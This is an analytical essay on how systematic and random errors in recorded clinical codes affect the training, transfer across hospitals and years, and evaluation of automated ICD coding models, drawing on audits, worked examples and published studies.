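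Yet the two ACI-Bench profiles are almost the same. They differ by no more than half a point on any dimension, while the scores of individual notes typically vary by about a point around their average. The profiles therefore cannot explain why the lists disagree on about a quarter of their codes.

Shing and colleagues infer that coders have other habits that the study's ten dimensions miss. That may be right, but random oversights would produce the same result. If each coder sometimes forgets to code a chronic illness, but in different notes, their averages will be similar even though their lists of codes differ.

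They also tried a separate profile for each note, based on that note's own answer key. The model's F1 on the two lists rose by about 23 to 25 points over the basic prompt, which they take as evidence that style varies from note to note. But such a profile reveals part of the answer. If a coder overlooked the patient's diabetes, the note may receive a low score for other illnesses, and the profile then tells the model to leave such illnesses out, treating the oversight as a matter of style. The added benefit was also modest, since the average profile had already produced most of the gain.

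A stronger test would swap the profiles. The model would code every note once with each list's profile, and researchers would compare each result with both lists. If the profiles captured real differences between the coders, each profile's output should match its own list better. Shing and colleagues show the output of both profiles for two sample notes, but report no overall scores for a swap.

### When a style breaks the rules

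In the strict sense, a coding style is a consistent choice among codings that the rules allow. The rubric covers more than that, because several of its extremes describe violations. The examples below follow the American rules for outpatient visits:

| Habit | The rule | Style or breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording that a patient has had no COVID-19 vaccine | The code is optional | Style |
| Always choosing unspecified codes | Use the most specific code the record supports | Breach, if the record has the detail |
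| Listing only the chief complaint | List all coexisting conditions that require or affect care | Breach, if the physician treated another condition |
| Coding anaemia from a low haemoglobin value | The physician must state the diagnosis | Breach |
| Coding "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia | Code the symptoms | Breach |

Shing and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences "approach the boundary of compliance" and mention diagnoses documented only as probable. Coding such a diagnosis for an outpatient is noncompliant. The high inference score for MIMIC-IV, however, may partly reflect the inpatient rule on such diagnoses, which its coders had to follow.

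Coders do have some room for choice. The man with heart failure takes a drug for his reflux, and the physician noted only that the reflux was stable. CMS and NCHS allow coders to list a chronic disease each time the patient receives treatment for it. One coder could count the continuing prescription as treatment, while another could decide that the physician did nothing about the reflux at this visit.

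If a clinic's coders regularly violate coding guidelines by turning laboratory values into diagnoses, a profile that describes this habit will raise the model's F1 score and make it repeat the violation. Shing and colleagues state that their framework measures preferences without endorsing them. A developer who uses it would still need someone to check the profile against the guidelines.

### How to tell a choice from a slip

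One way to separate variation from error is to ask the people who chose the labels to review their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, in anonymized form. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

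At least one label failed this test in 188 of the 500 pairs. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. Many pairs still had more than one valid label, so the original disagreement included both errors and legitimate variation.

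Whether a label counts as an error can depend on whether it is judged by the annotator who gave it or by a majority of the others. In one example, annotators compared a text that put the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the claim a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two of the other three accepted it.

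How much disagreement is error also depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's choices between AI answers, in which fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were pure error. The ACI-Bench auditors rejected roughly the same share of disputed codes. The share of error in coding is probably higher, though, because coding has rules that preferences lack and the auditors did not look for omissions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class variation as signal or noise in advance, which seems a sensible starting point for codes too.

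For clinical coding, each coder would have to justify the codes she listed and explain why she left out those that only her colleague listed. "I missed the line about diabetes" would reveal an error, while "We don't list conditions that the physician only mentions" would reveal a policy, which an auditor could then compare with the guidelines.

Having each coder code the same record twice would also help. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes which label an annotator believes is right from how consistently the annotator expresses that belief. If a coder lists the reflux in March but omits it when recoding the same note in June, she is probably being inconsistent. If she lists it both times and her colleague omits it both times, they probably have different policies. The auditor would still need to check both policies against the coding rules, because a coder can break a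 rule the same way every time.

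## What does a model learn from inconsistent codes?

A coding model trains only on the text and the codes recorded for it, so it learns how likely a coder is to list each code for a given text. That probability can differ greatly from the probability that the patient has the condition.

### From the patient's illness to the recorded code

Imagine 100 hospital stays with discharge summaries so similar that the model can't tell them apart. Sixty of the patients have anaemia after blood loss, but coders listed D62 for only 39 of the 100. If the model gives every stay the probability *p*, its average penalty is

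−0.39 ln *p* − 0.61 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest at *p* = 0.39, where it equals 0.67. At *p* = 0.60, the true share of anaemic patients, it is 0.76. Training would therefore move a model that started at the correct value of 0.60 towards 0.39.

The size of the gap depends on two error rates. Let *a* be the share of patients with the condition whose coders miss it, and *b* the share of patients without the condition who get the code anyway. For a patient whose notes are *x*, the code can reach the record by either route:

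P(recorded | *x*) = (1 − *a*) · P(true | *x*) + *b* · (1 − P(true | *x*))

Collecting terms gives

P(recorded | *x*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) · P(true | *x*) + *b*

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a general version of this that allows both error rates to differ from patient to patient.

If coders miss 35% of true cases and wrongly add the code for 1% of other patients, a patient with a 60% chance of anaemia gets 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.394. The same formula gives the other rows:

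| True chance of the condition | What a perfectly trained model predicts | Passes a 50% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | No |
| 40% | 27% | No |
| 60% | 39% | No, although it should |
| 80% | 52% | Yes |
| 100% | 65% | Yes |

With these error rates, a patient needs a true chance of about 77% to pass the cut-off. But the patients are still in the right order, because the formula is a straight line that rises with the true chance. A developer who knew *a* and *b* could lower the cut-off to 33% and select exactly the patients whose true chance is above 50%. The developer could also work backwards to the true chance itself:

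P(true | *x*) = (P(recorded | *x*) − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This fails if *a* and *b* add up to 1, because the code is then equally likely with or without the condition. Estimating the two rates also requires audited codes, which most developers don't have.

The error rates also depend on whether "true" means that the record supports the code or that the patient has the disease. Anaemia that a physician treated but never named counts towards *a* only under the second definition.

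### Two hospitals with different habits

The ranking can become unreliable when error rates differ between groups of patients. Suppose coders at one hospital list anaemia for 90% of the patients who have it, coders at another list it for 40%, and neither hospital adds false codes. A patient with an 80% chance of anaemia then scores 72% at the first hospital and 32% at the second.

At the first hospital, a patient with only a 50% chance of anaemia scores 45% and ranks above the patient at the second hospital with an 80% chance. Nobody at the second hospital can score more than 40%, even if they certainly have anaemia. To correct this, the developer would need to know each hospital's recording rate and set a separate cut-off for each (45% and 20%, to match a true chance of 50%).

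This assumes that the model can distinguish the hospitals. Even without their names, headings, abbreviations and note templates can be enough. If the model couldn't distinguish them, and each hospital supplied half of the similar patients, it would learn the average recording rate of 65% and give both patients with an 80% chance of being ill a score of 52%. That score matches neither hospital's records, but it puts the patients in the right order. So including the hospital's identity in a model's input can improve its agreement with the recorded codes while making it worse at identifying who is ill.

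A model may also learn the coding habits of individual physicians. In *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments*, Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) trained models on notes from a Taipei hospital where physicians code their own visits. They point out that physicians sometimes leave a detail out of the note and record it only through the code they pick, such as the one for pain in the left lower leg. A model can then get the code right only by guessing from other information, including the physician's coding preferences.

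One model was given the physician's identity and department, along with the drugs and procedures ordered. The share of recorded codes that appeared among its top five suggestions rose only from 79.6% to 80.1%. Since the model received all this information together, the result doesn't show how much the physicians' habits contributed, but their contribution can't have been large.

### Why more records do not help

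A larger training set reduces errors due to chance, but it does not correct for codes that coders leave out. If coders list a code for 39.4% of similar patients, an estimate from 100 stays will typically differ from that figure by about 5 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 stays by about half a point. Both estimates are centred on 39.4%, even though 60% of the patients have the condition.

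Some extra records can even do harm. Schlegel and colleagues started with almost 7.5 million training notes, many from repeat visits for which physicians had copied the earlier text and codes. When they removed repeat notes with an unchanged code list, 2.4 million were left, and the share of recorded codes in the model's top five rose from 55.7% to 69.1%. Some improvement was to be expected, because they had removed such repeats from the test notes as well. Still, a copied code adds no new judgment about the patient, and if the first code was wrong, each copy repeats the mistake.

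The best text-only model reached 90% of its full performance when trained on 5% of the remaining notes, and 99% when trained on half of them. Departments with more training notes did not score better, and those that used a wider variety of codes scored worse.

Schlegel and colleagues examined whether faulty labels were limiting the models' performance by comparing codes for patients who came to the clinic within a week of a hospital stay. Of 493 pairs of related codes from the two visits, 20% differed in detail. One patient's high blood fats were coded as "mixed" in hospital and "unspecified" at the clinic a few days later. They suggest that if 80% of labels are right, a model that finds 80% of the codes may be performing as well as it can.

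The two figures probably match by coincidence. A model can learn to reproduce a consistent mistake, so its score can exceed the share of labels that are correct. Conflicting codes also don't show whether the hospital or the clinic was wrong. Missing details in the notes would limit the model even if every code were right. Schlegel and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

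### When random errors average out

Random errors are much less harmful. If a coder occasionally types the wrong digit, regardless of the patient, *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and the ranking doesn't change. More data then helps, because the model gets closer to the correct ranking. *CCMN* (2021), a study of data with many labels per example, proves that if each label has fixed error rates and the training penalty corrects for them, the result approaches the best achievable one as the data grow.

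Random noise still makes patients harder to tell apart. With *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.01, the gap between a patient with a 60% probability and one with a 40% probability shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 13. Distinguishing them with the same confidence takes roughly 2.2 times as many records.

Menon and colleagues also show that a 50% cut-off can still classify patients correctly when error rates vary from patient to patient. For each patient, a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" must be equally likely, and both must be less likely than a correct label. Even then, the ranking can be wrong. A patient with a 90% true chance of a "yes" and a 40% error rate scores 58%, below a patient with a 70% true chance and a 10% error rate, who scores 66%, although both are correctly above 50%.

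Errors in clinical coding can't be balanced in this way. The American catalogue has about 70,000 diagnosis codes, so wrongly adding each one 1% of the time would put about 700 false codes on the average record. So *b* must be tiny for almost every code, while *a* can be large.

The ranking can also survive if coders make most of their errors on doubtful cases, provided that clear cases are no more prone to omission, relative to false codes, than doubtful ones. This would fit coders who overlook mild anaemia but record severe anaemia, but not a hospital whose coders leave out even obvious secondary diagnoses because they are short of time.

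### Low back pain in the radiology department

*Supervised Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of real coding errors, using American radiology notes. Expert coders checked the codes on 29,826 notes from several clinical sites. At least two experts reviewed each note, and a more experienced coder decided when they disagreed. Most of the research team worked for CodaMetrix, which develops coding software.

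The original list and the final one were identical for about two-thirds of the notes:

| Original codes compared with audited codes | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Identical | 65.2% |
| One code replaced by another | 14.0% |
| One or more codes missing | 8.3% |
| One or more extra codes | 7.8% |
| Other differences | 4.6% |

Most replacements changed more than the last characters of a code, which give details such as the exact part of the spine. In 41% of replacements the two codes came from different chapters of the catalogue, and in another 24% they came from different three-character categories within the same chapter.

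In the most common pattern, the original coders listed a symptom, such as low back pain (M54.5), when the rules called for the diagnosis that explained it, such as a narrowed spinal canal.

In the noise equation, *b* therefore depends on the text. For low back pain, *b* is close to zero in notes about a cough and high in notes about a damaged spine. Suppose coders add M54.5 to 70% of the notes that establish a spinal diagnosis. A model trained on these labels will give such notes a 70% chance of M54.5, even though the code is wrong for all of them. A note with no spinal diagnosis and a true 60% chance of needing M54.5 would rank below them.

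Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 174,532 notes with their original, unaudited codes. Each classifier used the words and short phrases in a note to predict one of the 100 most common codes. The researchers then tested the classifiers on a smaller set of notes that had both original and audited codes, scoring the same predictions against each set of codes. Mean average precision across the codes was 88.5% against the original codes and 48.1% against the audited ones.

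The score fell by more than 20 percentage points for 32 of the 100 codes, half of which were symptom codes. It changed by less than about 5 points for 42 codes and rose by more than about 5 for 8. Of the ten notes that the classifier ranked as most likely to need M54.5, the experts had assigned that code to only three. Most of the others had specific spinal diagnoses.

This model scored worse after experts corrected the test labels because it had learned the coders' mistakes. If the mistakes had been random, the model couldn't have predicted them, and its score should have improved after the correction. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns more generally that if one process labels both the training and the test data, a high score may only mean that the model has fitted the systematic errors.

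### A classifier that expects the confusion

Kim and colleagues then tried to correct the problem without recoding the training notes. For each code with noisy labels, such as M54.5, they looked for "confusion codes", the diagnoses that coders should have listed instead:

1. They ran the ordinary classifier on the notes set aside for development and took the 50 that it considered most likely to need M54.5.
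2. Among these, they picked the notes where the classifier predicted M54.5 but the experts had not assigned it, and collected the experts' codes as candidates.
3. Each candidate scored 1 divided by the note's rank, added up over all the notes where it appeared. They kept candidates with a total above 0.1.
4. They dropped candidates from a different chapter than the target code, unless one of the two codes was in the chapter for symptoms or the one for injuries.

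The ten published notes for M54.5 illustrate this. M48.061, the code for a narrowed spinal canal, appears at ranks 4, 5 and 10, so it scores 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.55 and stays. N63.12, a code for a breast lump, appears at rank 7 and scores 1/7, or about 0.14. This passes the third step, but the fourth removes the code because breast disease is in another chapter.

The new classifier sorts notes into three classes instead of two: those with neither kind of code, those with M54.5 and no confusion code, and those with at least one confusion code. A note with both M54.5 and a code for a narrowed spinal canal goes into the third class, because its M54.5 is probably a mistake. The prediction for M54.5 is the probability of the second class alone, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish unexplained back pain from back pain with a known cause.

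The researchers compared this method with several others on 16 codes with noisy labels:

| Method | Score on original codes | Score on audited codes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.5% | 48.1% |
| Neural network that predicts the target and confusion codes together | 79.4% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, then extra training on audited notes | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Three-class classifier | 73.5% | 63.3% |
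| Target code deleted from notes with a confusion code | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| Training on the audited notes alone | 9.5% | 8.0% |

Excluding the last method, which had far too little data, every method that scored higher than the ordinary classifier on the audited codes scored lower than it did on the original ones. A developer with only the original codes would have chosen the ordinary classifier, even though it was the worst of the five on the audited codes.

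### How far can the radiology result be trusted?

The result is convincing in direction but not in size. The paper reports the same scores, 88.5% and 48.1%, for 100 codes on the development notes and for 16 noisy codes on the test notes. Two different sets of codes and notes are very unlikely to produce exactly the same pair of scores.

The first version is also impossible given the paper's counts. Even if the 32 worst codes had all fallen from 100% to zero, and every other code had fallen as far as its group allows, the average drop over 100 codes would be about 37 points, less than the reported 40. The figures therefore probably belong to the 16 noisy codes, which the researchers had selected because their labels were bad. If the 32 worst codes fell by an average of 40 points, the average drop across all 100 would be closer to 15 points.

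The repair is even less certain. Its gain of 15 points over the ordinary classifier has a significance level of 9.9%, which misses the usual 5% standard. When the notes were divided differently, according to a footnote, the ordinary classifier scored 64.8% on audited codes, higher than the repaired classifier's 63.3% in the main comparison. The scores therefore depend heavily on which notes are in the test. Because these two scores come from different test notes, they don't show that the repair failed.

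The audited codes have faults too. Two experts chose identical lists for only 72% of notes, even though they could see the original codes, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Average precision also tends to fall when a code becomes rarer, so removing M54.5 from many notes would lower the score somewhat even if the classifier ranked the remaining M54.5 notes just as well.

For these reasons, the study is useful as history but not as a current estimate. Its classifiers counted words and phrases, a method that language models have since surpassed, and its notes came from a single specialty. Kim and colleagues planned to extend the work to pathology and to hospitals with different coding conventions.

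No later replication with modern models and newly audited codes appears to exist. In *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 papers published between 2016 and 2023, most of them on medical images, and classed only five as studies of language processing. Still, any type of model that closely fits the recorded codes will reproduce their systematic errors, and a more capable model may reproduce them more faithfully.

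### Moving a model to another hospital

If models learn local coding habits, they should lose accuracy when used at another hospital, and they do, often by a lot. In *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of model separately at three large Taiwanese hospitals and tested each version at all three. The table gives the micro F1 for each test. The last row shows the results for a model that the hospitals trained together by exchanging and averaging the model's internal numbers, without sharing patient records.

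| Trained at | Tested at Far Eastern Memorial | Tested at National Taiwan University | Tested at Taipei Veterans General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern Memorial | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| National Taiwan University | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Taipei Veterans General | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| All three together | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Coding habits can hardly explain F1 scores of 0.11. The French intensive care physicians described earlier disagreed more than most coders, yet their figures work out to an average pairwise F1 of about 0.5. Chen and colleagues mention differences in physicians, coders, diseases and writing style, and note that Taipei Veterans General had a very different mix of codes from the other two hospitals. Something about its notes or code lists must have been unusual.

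The joint model did much better than a model from another hospital, but never as well as the local one. At National Taiwan University Hospital it was 16 points behind the local model. A gap would be expected if hospitals code similar notes differently, because one model can't fit every hospital's coding. It could equally mean that averaging three models is an imperfect way to train one.

A newer Taiwanese study, *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller loss. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung. Its F1 was 0.80 on other summaries from the same period (2019 to 2021), 0.78 at the same hospital in late 2024, and 0.64 at a hospital in Taitung, on the other side of the island.

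The small measured loss in performance over time may understate the real loss. By late 2024 the Kaohsiung coders were using a prototype of the team's coding system in their daily work. If they accepted some of its suggestions, the recorded codes would have moved closer to what a similar model predicts.

Coding habits do not seem to explain all of the loss between hospitals. When the researchers removed near-identical summaries with identical codes from the training data, F1 rose by less than 1 point on the original test set but by 6 points in Taitung. Removing duplicates doesn't change how Kaohsiung's coders work. More likely, the model trained with the duplicates had relied too heavily on phrases that recur in Kaohsiung's summaries.

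*Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) describes another test, in which diagnosis models trained on MIMIC-III were applied without further training to 1,118 notes from another collection and performed about as well as on MIMIC itself. But this test involved at most five codes per note, and the score measured only how well the models ranked patients. If one hospital lists a condition less often than another, but equally so for all its patients, the ranking within each hospital stays the same, while F1 would fall because it depends on a cut-off.

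### Moving a model to another year

Liu, He and Huang (2024), in *Time Matters*, divided MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into four three-year periods between 2008 and 2019. They trained a model on each period to predict the 50 most common codes, using equal numbers of notes, and tested it on all four. In almost every case, a model trained on another period, whether earlier or later, did significantly worse than one trained on the period being tested. The gap was usually larger when the periods were further apart.

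The loss was also larger where the text had changed more. The correlation was around 0.87 on the measures that best captured meaning, so changes in the notes may explain much of the loss. However, the correlation is based on only a dozen pairs of periods, and coding habits could have changed at the same time as the text. Liu and colleagues also used software to translate the older ICD-9 codes, which may account for some of the apparent change in coding.

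Insurance claims show a different pattern of change over a single year. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) tested models that predict diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures over the next three months. They trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. This is a fairer comparison than testing an old model on old and new patients, because the new patients may be harder to predict.

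The older model was clearly worse on the whole population in only 9.7% of 1,010 tests, but it was worse for at least one group of patients in 93.0% of them. So an overall score can hide the effect of a coding change that involves only a few kinds of patient. Changes in treatment, testing or the mix of patients can have the same effect.

### How much of the loss is coding habit?

Coding habits could account for much of the loss in some settings. The style profiles that Shing and colleagues tested raised F1 on outpatient notes by at least 15 points, though probably in part by correcting the model's own mistakes. The 14-point loss between Kaohsiung and Taitung is small enough for differences in habit to explain all of it, but the effect of removing duplicates shows that they don't necessarily do so.

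Researchers often don't test new coding models on records from other institutions. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) relies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and its authors acknowledge that the results may not reflect coding practices elsewhere.

None of the transfer studies separates the effect of coding habits from the effect of differences in patients and notes. To do that, coders from one hospital would have to recode notes from the other. Suppose Kaohsiung's coders recoded a sample of Taitung's summaries and the model's F1 on that sample rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Coding differences would then account for about 10 points of the 14-point drop, and the other 4 would come from Taitung's patients and the way its physicians write.

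## Why can a model's measured accuracy mislead?

Researchers usually score a coding model against the recorded codes, so the model loses points when it finds a condition the coders missed and gains points when it repeats one of their mistakes. Its measured accuracy can therefore be lower or higher than its real accuracy.

### Three models and one hundred patients

Suppose the records of 100 hospital stays support a certain code. Coders assigned it to 65 of them and to 5 other stays that should not have it, so 70 stays carry the code. Three models code the same stays. The first assigns the code to exactly the 100 stays that should have it. The second has learned the coders' habits and assigns it to exactly the 70 stays the coders chose. The third assigns it to 90 of the stays that should have it and 10 that should not, and its errors are unrelated to the coders' errors.

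| Model | Cases predicted | F1 on the recorded codes | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every true case | 100 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Copies the coders | 70 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Makes its own errors | 100 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The model that finds every true case shares 65 cases with the recorded list. Against that list, its precision is 65/100 and its recall is 65/70, so its F1 is 2 × 65 / (100 + 70) = 0.76. If the copying model is scored against the true cases, precision and recall swap and F1 stays the same. A perfect model's F1 against the recorded list therefore always equals the coders' F1 against the true cases.

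The copying model scores highest against the recorded codes, so a developer who saw only those scores would choose it, even though it misses 35 patients and is the least accurate of the three.

A model can learn to copy coders' errors only if those errors follow a pattern. Such a pattern caused the radiology classifiers' scores to drop from 88.5% to 48.1% on audited codes. Random errors in the test labels mostly lower a model's score, while systematic errors can raise it.

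### Coder agreement is not a ceiling

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can agree with a coder more closely than two coders agree with each other. Researchers often assume this is impossible.

Suppose a second coder is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated errors. She lists the code for 65 of the hundred patients who should have it and for 5 who should not. The two coders will have about 42 true cases in common (65% of 65), so the F1 between their lists is 2 × 42 / (70 + 70) = 0.60. A model that finds every true case scores 0.76 against either list, which is 16 points above the supposed ceiling, even though it reproduces neither coder's errors.

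*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how often annotators agree with each other, which researchers can observe, from how often each annotator is right, which they cannot. Coders who make unrelated errors agree less often than they are right, as in this example, but coders who share a habit can agree more often than they are right. Two coders who omit the same 35 patients and wrongly add the same 5 would agree perfectly, yet each would have an F1 of only 0.76 against the truth.

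A model can also exceed the level of agreement between human coders by learning one hospital's coding habits. In *Read, Attend, and Code* (2021), two certified coders recoded 508 randomly chosen discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The study compared their codes, and then its model's predictions, with the codes recorded by the hospital's own coders. A later summary of this work, *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022), reports that the model outperformed the human baseline "to a great extent".

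The model was better at predicting what the Boston hospital's coders had listed, but this is weak evidence that it was the better coder. Unlike the hired coders, it had trained on that hospital's code lists. The hired coders also worked from discharge summaries and worked quickly, finishing all 508 in about 30 hours over a week. Even if each of them worked 30 hours, each averaged more than eight summaries an hour, at least twice the three or four records that coders usually complete.

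### How many codes are missing from MIMIC-III?

Nobody has recoded the whole of MIMIC-III by hand, which would be slow and expensive. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated the number of missing codes with software instead:

1. They located the "discharge diagnosis" section, a short list of the patient's conditions, in 92% of 52,726 discharge summaries.
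2. They ran MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms and links them to codes, on these sections. It searched for the 400 most frequent codes, which make up 76% of all code entries.
3. For each of the 400 codes, they read ten random sections where coders had listed the code but MedCAT had not found it. These 4,000 readings yielded 864 missed terms, such as abbreviations and synonyms, which they added to the program.
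4. They ran the improved program again. If it found a code that the coders had not listed, they counted the code as possibly missing.
5. A qualified coder and a doctoral student with no professional coding experience checked up to ten predictions per code. They accepted 95.5% of the predictions that matched a recorded code and 87.9% of the possibly missing ones.

For the ten most frequent codes, the share of possibly missing cases ranged from 0% to 35%. The most frequent code, for high blood pressure, was possibly missing from 3,312 stays, or 16%. The paper's headline figure, that frequent codes are undercoded by "up to 35%", is therefore the worst result among the ten codes.

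Some of these omissions are probably not real. The reviewers rejected about one in eight of the possibly missing codes they checked, although Searle and colleagues then excluded the codes that failed. Ten checks are also too few to judge the program's accuracy on any single code. Even if the reviewers had approved all ten for high blood pressure, the program could still have been wrong in almost a third of such cases.

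The reviewers marked whether MedCAT had identified the right condition, but this doesn't show whether the rules required that code. Searle and colleagues give the example of septicaemia, a severe blood infection. The diagnosis section may mention it only in general terms while the rest of the summary names the bacterium. A coder who listed the more specific code has left nothing out, but the program still reports the general code as missing.

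The method also misses some omissions because the diagnosis section is so short. For the three most common codes, MedCAT found only 25% to 39% of the recorded cases in that section. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026), which turned the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV into tables, found a similar gap. The section listed an average of 3.3 diagnoses per stay, while the administrative record had 12.4 codes. The method cannot detect that a coder missed a condition if the summary mentions it only outside the diagnosis section.

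The figures for high blood pressure suggest an omission rate about twice the published 16%. If 3,312 is 16% of the recorded cases, coders listed the code for about 20,700 stays. MedCAT found high blood pressure in the diagnosis section for 25% to 39% of those, or roughly 5,200 to 8,100. Adding the 3,312 stays where the section named it but coders had not listed the code gives a total of about 8,500 to 11,400, so coders omitted the code in 29% to 39% of the stays where the section named the condition. Some of the 3,312 may have had a more specific code for high blood pressure instead, so the true rate is probably lower.

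Searle and colleagues also found that longer diagnosis sections contained more possibly missing codes (a correlation of 0.50), and they infer that coders miss more in complicated cases. This is plausible because coders work under time pressure, but longer sections also give the program more conditions to find. The number of missing codes would therefore rise with length even if coders overlooked the same share every time.

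One statement in the paper conflicts with the American rules. Searle and colleagues write that coders may not infer a condition from a test result, which is correct, and that they may not code a diagnosis written as "possible", which is true of American outpatients but not of hospital stays like those in MIMIC-III. (The stays date from 2001 to 2012, so this comparison assumes that the principle of today's inpatient rule already applied.)

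Searle and colleagues do not report how their reviewers treated such wording, so it is unclear whether the mistake affected the results. If the reviewers rejected "possible pneumonia" as grounds for a pneumonia code, they undercounted the missing codes.

Allergies show a much larger gap between text and codes. Schwethelm and colleagues found at least one named allergen in the discharge summaries of 169,595 stays in MIMIC-IV, but allergy codes in only 2,211 administrative records. Coders may have had good reason to omit most allergies, since an allergy often has no bearing on the stay. But a model that gave an allergy code to every stay with a documented allergy would be marked wrong about 99% of the time when scored against the recorded codes.

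### When a model's false positives are correct

If coders omit many conditions, some of the model predictions scored as errors should turn out to be correct. Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2020) checked this on MIMIC-III in *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention*. They wanted to give physicians a short, current list of each patient's medical problems. Their model read the notes written up to discharge from intensive care and learned to recognise problems from the recorded codes.

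An expert review covered the 50 false positives in which one trained model had the most confidence. The model had predicted these problems with high probability, but the coders had not listed them. In 37 of the 50 cases (74%), the patient did have the problem.

The other 13 were often understandable, because radiologists tend to mention anything that might be abnormal and let the treating physician judge whether it matters. The model had sometimes treated such a remark as a diagnosis, which American hospital coders are not allowed to do.

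The 74% applies only to the model's most confident false positives. Less confident predictions are more likely to be wrong, so the share among all false positives is presumably lower. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%. The reviewers also knew that every case was a supposed error of the model, and Lovelace and colleagues expected many of the predictions to be correct, which may have made the reviewers more generous to the model.

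The reviewers asked whether the patient had the problem, without applying coding rules. A coder may correctly leave out a condition that played no part in the stay, so although all 37 predictions were successes for a problem list, some could still be errors for a bill.

A few corrections of this kind can change a score a lot. In the hip fracture example, the model predicted five codes, three of which were on the recorded list of four, for an F1 of 0.67. One of its two false positives was acute kidney failure. If the patient did have kidney failure and the coder should have listed it, the correct list would have five codes, the model would have predicted four of them, and its F1 would be 0.80.

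Codes that experts assigned for research can have similar gaps. *From Documents to Spans* describes an outpatient note about a woman who sprained her wrist when she hit her arm on a pole while playing tennis. The experts coded only the sprain. The model also predicted codes for striking an object and for racquet sports, and both counted as false positives, giving an F1 of 0.50. The paper concludes that the expert list is incomplete. But American coders don't have to report the cause of an injury unless a state or an insurer requires it, so both lists are probably acceptable.

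### Codes without evidence in the text

Even a complete and correct code list would be an unfair test if the model were not given the evidence for it. The Boston hospital's coders worked from the full chart, which includes progress notes, nursing notes and test reports, but most models read only the discharge summary.

MIMIC-III has 2,083,180 notes for 58,362 hospital stays, or about 36 per stay, and fewer than 3% of the notes are discharge summaries. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) follows the usual practice of using only the summaries. Its model also uses only the first 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each summary, although the longest has 7,567. This cut-off probably does little harm, since Gan and colleagues report that shortening the text from 4,000 to 2,500 words hardly changed the results of several models. Discarding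 the other notes could matter far more. Developers using MIMIC-IV cannot include most of these notes, because the public version omits them.

*From Documents to Spans* estimates how many codes lack support. For each recorded code in the MIMIC-IV data, the researchers instructed a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to copy a supporting passage from the discharge summary or answer that there was none. The model found a passage for 78.2% of the 1,765,371 code entries and none for 20.6%. The researchers could not process the remaining answers.

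The 20.6% is approximate because a language model made these judgements. The model may have missed an abbreviation and reported no evidence where a coder would have found some. It may also have accepted weak passages. A later automated check of the researchers' first collection of passages, which included some official code descriptions, found that only 77% supported their code in enough detail to distinguish it from similar codes. This suggests that the share of codes without proper support could be higher than 20.6%.

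If 20.6% is right, a model that lists every code the summary supports and nothing else would have a recall of 79% on the recorded codes and an F1 of about 0.89, even if the coders had made no mistakes. To score higher, it would have to guess. For example, a summary might list insulin among the medications without mentioning diabetes, and a model can learn that coders usually list diabetes for such patients. The guess would often be right, but a hospital could not use it to justify a bill.

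De-identification removes more evidence. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that the software that deleted names and dates from MIMIC's notes also deleted some clinical terms and parts of section headings. The models therefore lack some of the words that the coders saw.

Some researchers drop the codes that are hardest to find in the text. *ShifaMind* (2026) tests a model on 50 common codes from MIMIC-IV but leaves out three of the 50 most common. Two record where an injury or other event occurred, and the third records contact with COVID-19. The researchers explain that discharge notes lack reliable evidence for these codes and that early versions of the model scored near zero on them. They replaced them with the next most frequent codes, which are for low potassium, high potassium and a raised white blood cell count.

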